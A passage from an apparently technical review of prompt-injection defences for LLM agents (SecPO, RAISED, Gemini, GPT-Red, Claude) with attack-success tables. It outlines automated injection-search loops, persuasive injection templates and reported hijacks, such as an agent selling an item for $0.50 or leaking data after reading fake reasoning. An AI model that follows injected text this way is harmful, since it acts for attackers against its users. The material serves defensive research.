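This affects how long the model keeps learning from an example. Suppose β is 0.1 and an injection multiplies the undefended model's odds of giving the attacker's answer rather than the user's by *e*<sup>40</sup>. (Such large factors are possible because they apply to the probability of a whole answer.) The table shows how much weight each loss gives this example in the model's update.

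| Stage of training | DPO | SecPO |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| After training has reduced those odds by *e*<sup>40</sup> | 0.02 | 0.50 |

At the second stage, the model has only undone the effect of the injection, but DPO already gives the example little weight. SecPO gives it about 28 times as much. If an injection has no effect on the undefended model, the two losses give the example the same weight. In a comparison without attack search, the average log-probability of the attacker's answer fell to about −400 with DPO and −700 with SecPO.

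### The attack search and its results

SecPO starts with the same kind of example as Meta-SecAlign, a request and one block of data with an injection at the start or end. It then searches for a stronger injection:

1. Eight parallel searches begin with different templates, such as a claim of authority or an urgent correction.
2. The current model responds to each injected input.
3. A judge model scores each response from 1 to 10 for progress towards the attacker's goal and suggests improvements.
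4. An attacker model rewrites the injections, and the cycle repeats until each search has tried 30 versions.
5. The best of the 240 injections goes into the training example.

SecPO places each injection at random at the start or end of the data, and its search then changes only the wording. The model therefore trains on the most effective wording the search can find for that position. Even if the model were much more vulnerable at one end, the search would not move more injections there.

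The search also became less useful as training went on. The Llama run had about 75 updates, and after the 30th the search rarely found an effective injection. But attacks with 800 attempts succeeded against the finished model in 12% of cases. A larger search budget late in training might have exposed more of the remaining weaknesses.

Chen and colleagues tested the effects of the search and the new loss separately on 1,024 single-response cases. The genetic search and TAP had up to 800 attempts per case, and PISmith, the trained attacker, had 10.

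| Model | Attack | Meta-SecAlign | With attack search, DPO loss | With attack search, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genetic search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained attacker | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Genetic search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Trained attacker | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

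Both changes helped against every attack. On Qwen, the trained attacker's success rate fell from 94.0% with Meta-SecAlign to 1.8% with SecPO, and the genetic search's fell from 93.7% to 13.3%. The strongest of the three attacks was the trained attacker against Meta-SecAlign and the genetic search against SecPO, so the highest success rate fell from 94.0% to 13.3%.

The Qwen model was trained on a fixed set of attacks found against Llama, so this isn't adversarial training in the strict sense. Its results suggest that strong attacks found against one model can be worth reusing to train another.

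### What SecPO's position ablation varies

SecPO's "placement" experiment varies where artificial tokens sit within an injection. It does not test transfer between positions, because the injection stays in the same part of the context. To reduce the computation needed for the search, Chen and colleagues added ten of these tokens to each injection and adjusted their numerical values directly. They put the tokens in randomly chosen gaps between the injection's sentences or after its last word.

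| Location of the artificial tokens | Attack success, 5 search steps | Attack success, 10 search steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random gaps | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| Between sentences | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| End of the injection | 4.4% | 2.2% |

These rates are for fixed attacks on SEP. Ordinary Meta-SecAlign training, without artificial tokens, had a rate of 1.8%, and none of the six versions improved on it. Some also damaged the model. The version with ten steps and the tokens between sentences scored 25.9% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training. The results are a reason to search over real text, but they don't show whether a model trained on injections at one position resists them at another.

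### From single responses to agent runs

SecPO's tests on agents are more informative about transfer because its training data contained no agent runs. In the adaptive AgentDojo test, each attempt put the same injection in every slot the attack could use and ran the agent from start to finish. The attacks succeeded against the SecPO version of Qwen in 7 of 80 cases (8.8%, 95% interval 3.6% to 17.2%), compared with 63 of 80 for Meta-SecAlign. Resistance learned from one block of data therefore carried over to runs in which the agent could encounter hostile text at several steps.

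The test can't show whether an old or a new injection caused a successful attack, because all the copies were identical. The software also repeated the user's request after tool outputs, which helps the defence. AgentDojo has only one user request per run, so the test doesn't cover the case that defeated Meta-SecAlign in the delayed-injection experiments, where a second user message followed the hostile text.

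On DTaP, a larger benchmark with fixed attacks, attacks succeeded in 50.8% of 1,838 cases against the undefended model, 45.9% against Meta-SecAlign and 7.6% against SecPO. In the 123 cases where the attacker had added hostile text to at least two tools, 63 attacks succeeded against the undefended model, 41 against Meta-SecAlign and 4 against SecPO. This is good evidence that SecPO resists several injections at once. But in the examples that Chen and colleagues print in full, the hostile text is in tool descriptions, so the result may not apply equally to old tool outputs. They count how many DTaP cases use each kind of placement but don't give separate success rates.

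SecPO's resistance also extended to images. An adaptive attack that wrote instructions on pictures succeeded in 77% to 100% of cases against Meta-SecAlign, depending on the goal, and in none against SecPO, although neither had trained on images. A rule based on the role marker for untrusted data might produce this result, and should also work for old tool outputs. It is not obvious that a rule about particular phrases or the first and last words of a text would do so. The experiment doesn't establish which rule the model uses.

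The attacks that still worked often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. In one case, the user asked the agent to repair a Python environment, and according to a README file, the tests would pass only if the agent also added a helper program based on MD5, a weak hash function. The agent did both. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also completed the user's task. An attacker could also exploit this weakness with an old injection that describes a step that would become plausible only later in the run.

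### Transfer across length

Adversarial training can also protect against attacks longer than those in the training data. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), Fu and colleagues studied jailbreaks with a hostile suffix. They showed theoretically that, for a simplified transformer that learns a linear rule from examples, the training suffixes need to grow only with the square root of the attack suffix's length. Resisting suffixes four times as long would therefore require training suffixes about twice as long. Their experiments on open language models showed a matching trend.

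This greatly reduces the compute needed for training, since short suffixes are easier to search for. But every suffix comes at the end of the prompt, so the result shows transfer across lengths only when the position stays the same. A model trained on 20-token injections at the end of the newest email could resist a 100-token injection there and still follow a 20-token line in the older notice. The attacks were also jailbreaks, which the user writes, so the model couldn't learn to rely on a role marker for outside data.

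### Training on injections throughout a run

RAISED, the method of Dhouib and colleagues, does train on old injections. A frozen copy of the model invents a task with working tools, solves it without any attack, and then writes injections for some of the tool outputs. A second copy, the student, reads the same run and learns to predict what the frozen copy wrote in the clean version. The loss is

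*L*(θ) = E<sub>τ</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> D<sub>KL</sub>( *q*<sub>i</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>θ</sub>(· | *h*′<sub>i</sub>) )

For each token *i* that the agent wrote, *q*<sub>i</sub> is the frozen model's next-token probabilities given the clean history. The student's probabilities *p*<sub>θ</sub> depend on *h*′<sub>i</sub>, which is either the clean history or the injected one. The divergence D<sub>KL</sub> is zero when *q*<sub>i</sub> and *p*<sub>θ</sub> match.

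The loss sums over tokens from every step. If a run has six tool calls and a final answer, an injection in the second tool output comes before five of the agent's actions. The student has to match the clean behaviour at all five, so one injection provides training at ages 0 to 4. There is also no need to work out which tokens caused a failure, because every token has its own target.

Each model trained on 10,000 runs it had generated itself, most designed to need three to eight tool calls, with injections in about half of the training examples. The attack writer saw the tool output and the attacker's goal, but not the user's request, and could choose where in the output to put its text. Dhouib and colleagues compared RAISED with their own shorter run of the Meta-SecAlign recipe, which uses single blocks of data. The table gives success rates for fixed attacks, averaged over three training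 runs for each defence.

| Model | Benchmark | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign recipe | RAISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | AgentDojo | 39.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | AgentDyn | 53.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | AgentDojo | 11.7% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | AgentDyn | 17.6% | 7.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | AgentDojo | 5.8% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | AgentDyn | 4.2% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

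On Gemma, training on old injections gave no visible security advantage over recent-only training. It seems to have helped on Nemotron, but RAISED also trained for about twice as many steps there. When the Meta-SecAlign recipe ran for the same number of steps, its rates fell to 0.7% on AgentDojo and 3.0% on AgentDyn, much closer to RAISED. But the extra training badly damaged the model, which scored 13.4% on a set of programming problems, compared with 67.8% without a defence and 66.2% with RAISED.

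The clearest benefit of RAISED is therefore in utility. A further test on Gemma compared DPO with RAISED's loss using the same runs and injections. Average attack success was 1.0% on AgentDojo and 1.6% on AgentDyn for both, but RAISED's loss left the agent with slightly higher utility, at 83.5% versus 82.2% on AgentDojo and 60.0% versus 55.6% on AgentDyn. Dhouib and colleagues did not test whether placing injections in the newest output works better than spreading them over the run when the rest of the training is the same. Fixed attacks already have a success rate close to 1%, so such a test would probably need stronger attacks to reveal a difference.

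ToolHazard, by Mou and colleagues, generates training environments as well as tests. Its training set has 60 environments, separate from the 28 in the benchmark, and its tasks average 14.85 steps. The environments are live programs, so they support reinforcement learning on the agent's own actions as well as fine-tuning on recorded ones. An agent can therefore face the consequences of its own earlier mistakes during training, which isn't possible with RAISED's recorded runs.

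ToolHazard adds the hostile text to the end of a field and favors fields that the agent reads early, so agents trained on its data get plenty of practice with old injections but less with new ones that arrive late. Mou and colleagues report that this training improved security on their own benchmark and AgentDojo while preserving utility, but we can't tell from an overall improvement how much the early placement contributed.

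SecPO searches for strong wording but places it in a single block of data, while RAISED spreads injections over a run but doesn't search for stronger wording. Combining the two would take a lot of compute but is possible. With 5,000 injected runs and 240 candidates for each, the developer would test 1.2 million injections. If each context had 10,000 tokens, as in the earlier example, the model would process about 0.65 billion tokens for attacks in the last 500 tokens and 10.8 billion for attacks that began after token 1,000.

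## What developers report about deployed agents

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic train their models against prompt injections and publish some of their test results, mostly in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The tests use real products and sometimes very strong attackers, but developers choose what to test and publish, and they benefit commercially from low attack success rates. How much a test can show about transfer depends on whether the injection was in the newest tool output, whether the run continued for further steps or turns, and whether the developer breaks down the results by where the injection was placed.

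### Google's defence of Gemini 2.5

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trained a Gemini model that newer versions have replaced. Each test began with a conversation of up to ten turns that contained a secret, such as the user's passport number. The user then asked for a summary of an email or calendar event, and the retrieved text contained an injection. The attack succeeded if Gemini made a working function call that sent the secret to the attacker.

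The conversations varied, but the injection was always in the newest tool output and the attack had to work in the next response, so the tests covered only injections at age 0.

The attacker didn't know the secret or the earlier conversation, so it had to find one injection that worked in many conversations. Google used three automated searches. TAP rewrote the most promising injections, Actor-Critic used one model to write injections and another to suggest improvements, and Beam Search added random tokens and kept those that made success more likely. In every setting, at least one search found an injection that worked against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in over 70% of test conversations. Finding a highly successful injection cost less than $10.

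Google then built training data from these attacks:

1. Generate realistic conversations with many different tools, histories and secrets.
2. Find injections that succeed, and have a language model write thousands of variations.
3. For each successful attack, add a warning after the retrieved text and ask the model again. Keep answers that do the user's task and ignore the injection.
4. Fine-tune the model on the injected conversations and these safe answers, and add reinforcement learning.

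The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows the share of unseen conversations in which the best injection from each search worked. The searches ran separately against each model, with no external defences.

| Tool | Search | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
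| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average rate fell from 89% to 42%. Resistance carried over to the unfamiliar calendar tool against two of the searches but hardly at all against TAP, even though the injection was still in the newest output.

Results were much more favourable with static attacks. On 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, attack success fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's resistance if they had tested only static attacks.

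Adding the warning after the retrieved text worked better than fine-tuning in the calendar test. It cut TAP's success rate to 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. Placing a description and examples of prompt injections before the retrieved text helped much less. Shi and colleagues attribute much of this difference to position, though the two texts also differed in content. The warning told the model not to reveal private information, so it could also block sharing that the user wants.

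Another of Google's defences uses a separate model to check whether the agent's proposed action makes sense given the user's request. This model isn't given the retrieved text, so it can't learn to ignore text in a particular place. It was the strongest defence in Google's tests, but it may miss attacks that resemble the user's task. If the user asks the agent to forward work emails, for example, forwarding them to an attacker may look plausible.

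Shi and colleagues break their results down by tool, type of secret and text format, but not by where the injection was placed. They tested only attacks that needed one additional function call, and they note that the warning and the separate judges may work less well against more complex attacks.

### OpenAI's trained attacker

OpenAI trains an attacker model called GPT-Red alongside the models it attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a training round as follows:

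1. The software chooses a task, a defender model, an attacker goal and a place for the injection, which is typically one tool call.
2. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original tool output. It writes an injection, tests it on the defender and revises it.
3. The software inserts the final version, and the defender continues its run from that point.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.

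When the defender resumes, the injection is in the newest tool output. The reward also depends on completing the task, so the run has to continue, and a harmful action several steps later can lower the defender's reward. This training could teach a model to keep resisting an injection as it gets older, which Meta-SecAlign's single-response examples cannot do. How much practice the model gets at this depends on how many steps usually follow the insertion.

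GPT-Red can edit only one tool response or a limited set of files. The training therefore leaves out attacks split across several tool responses, although GPT-Red may be able to split an attack across files. In some settings, it can build up an attack over several turns of conversation.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker, also called GPT-Red, that beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of an earlier red-teaming contest, compared with 13% for human contestants. In red-teaming, people try to break a model so that its developer can fix the weaknesses. GPT-Red also attacked a live vending-machine agent, made it sell an expensive item for $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order. In another attack, it used a search result that imitated the defender's private reasoning. The defender treated the text as its own reasoning and ran a command that leaked simulated user data.

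OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 and continued this approach for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results for both models.

| Test | Attacks | What the rate counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test | Adaptive, by GPT-Red | Successful attempts | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | 1,810 collected attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

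Gray Swan is a security company that runs red-teaming contests. The version of Astra in its test had safeguards on. OpenAI doesn't say whether safeguards were on for Sol in that test or for either model in the internal test.

GPT-Red adapts to its target, but Astra trained against the same kind of attacker, so the internal result may overstate Astra's resistance to other strategies. The Gray Swan test uses attacks from outside OpenAI, but Gray Swan collected them in contests held months before Astra's release, so an attacker who adapted them to Astra might do better.

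Even at a success rate of 0.21% per attempt, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the successes may cluster in a few scenarios, which would leave some users much more exposed than others.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol scored 100% for connected apps and 91.0% for search and function calling on older tests with known attacks in tool outputs. OpenAI has since dropped both tests because recent models score too highly for them to be useful. According to the card, GPT-Red controls only one message in each final attack.

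TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded against Sol in about 0.05% of direct attacks, where the user writes the hostile text, but in 3.77% of attacks through tools and outside content. How well a model resists hostile user messages is therefore a poor predictor of how well it resists hostile tool outputs.

### Anthropic's results by setting

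Anthropic reports some of the lowest attack success rates, but the rates depend heavily on the kind of agent, the number of attempts and the safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model that is no longer Anthropic's newest. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Attacks on Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, succeeded in 16.5% of cases within 15 attempts.

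TechFeed reports that Anthropic developed this benchmark with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its 28 scenarios cover coding, tool use and control of graphical interfaces, and its 1,130 attacks were chosen because they work widely. The government partners make the benchmark more independent than an internal test, but Anthropic helped design it.

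The results for Opus 5 and Astra aren't directly comparable because the two companies' cards use different sets of Gray Swan attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol is in both cards, with a rate of 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on Anthropic's set, and Astra's was about a third of Sol's on OpenAI's. This suggests that Opus 5 is harder to attack than Astra, but differences in safeguards could also affect the comparison.

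Browser agents can be much more vulnerable when their safeguards are off. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If these scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true rate could still be as high as 2.8%.

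A low rate of successful injections for the whole product doesn't show what the model itself has learned, so the effect of the safeguards matters when judging transfer. If a filter removes an injection as soon as the tool output arrives, the model never has to resist it, then or later.

Results for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, show how much the setting and number of attempts can change the picture. VentureBeat reports these rates from its system card:

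| Agent | Safeguards | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Off | 200 | 0% |
| Graphical interface, extended reasoning | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface, extended reasoning | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, extended reasoning | On | 200 | 57.1% |

The coding result alone could make this model look immune. Anthropic also published results for other types of agent, which makes its report much more useful, although the results are grouped by type of agent and not by where the injection appears in the context.

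### Where the injections sat

The developers' tests give the following answers to the three questions about placement. The Anthropic row covers only the Opus 5 results above.

| Test | Injection in the newest tool output? | Tested after further steps or turns? | Results by placement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-Red tests of GPT-5.6 and Astra | One message, with its place set by the scenario | Not stated | No |
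| Gray Swan test of Astra | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Not specified in the reported results | Not specified in the reported results | None in the reported results |

Even when a run continues after the agent reads an injection, an overall success rate can't show whether the agent followed the injection immediately or later.

The reports also can't show why one model resists injections better than its predecessor. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, OpenAI changed its pre-training data, how it graded reinforcement learning, and its robustness training. Astra's lower attack success rate could come from any of these changes, from its greater general ability or, in the Gray Swan test, from its safeguards.

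### What outside tests add

Outside testing reduces the problem of developers judging their own products. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in November 2025, "very strong" Gray Swan attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Success rates against competing models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached 92%.

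Wizwand's leaderboard *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists May 2026 results from another benchmark. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% against GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are older models, and the leaderboard gives only overall rates.

Szczepaniak and colleagues found that commercial agents such as Codex and Claude Code followed delayed injections far more often than immediate ones, so their test is more informative about older injections.

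Developers could investigate this with tools they already have. OpenAI's software inserts each GPT-Red attack at a known point and can record when the harmful action occurs. OpenAI could publish success rates by the number of steps between the injection and the action, then repeat the test with a new user request after the agent has read the injection. It could do this without revealing its training data or publishing working attacks.
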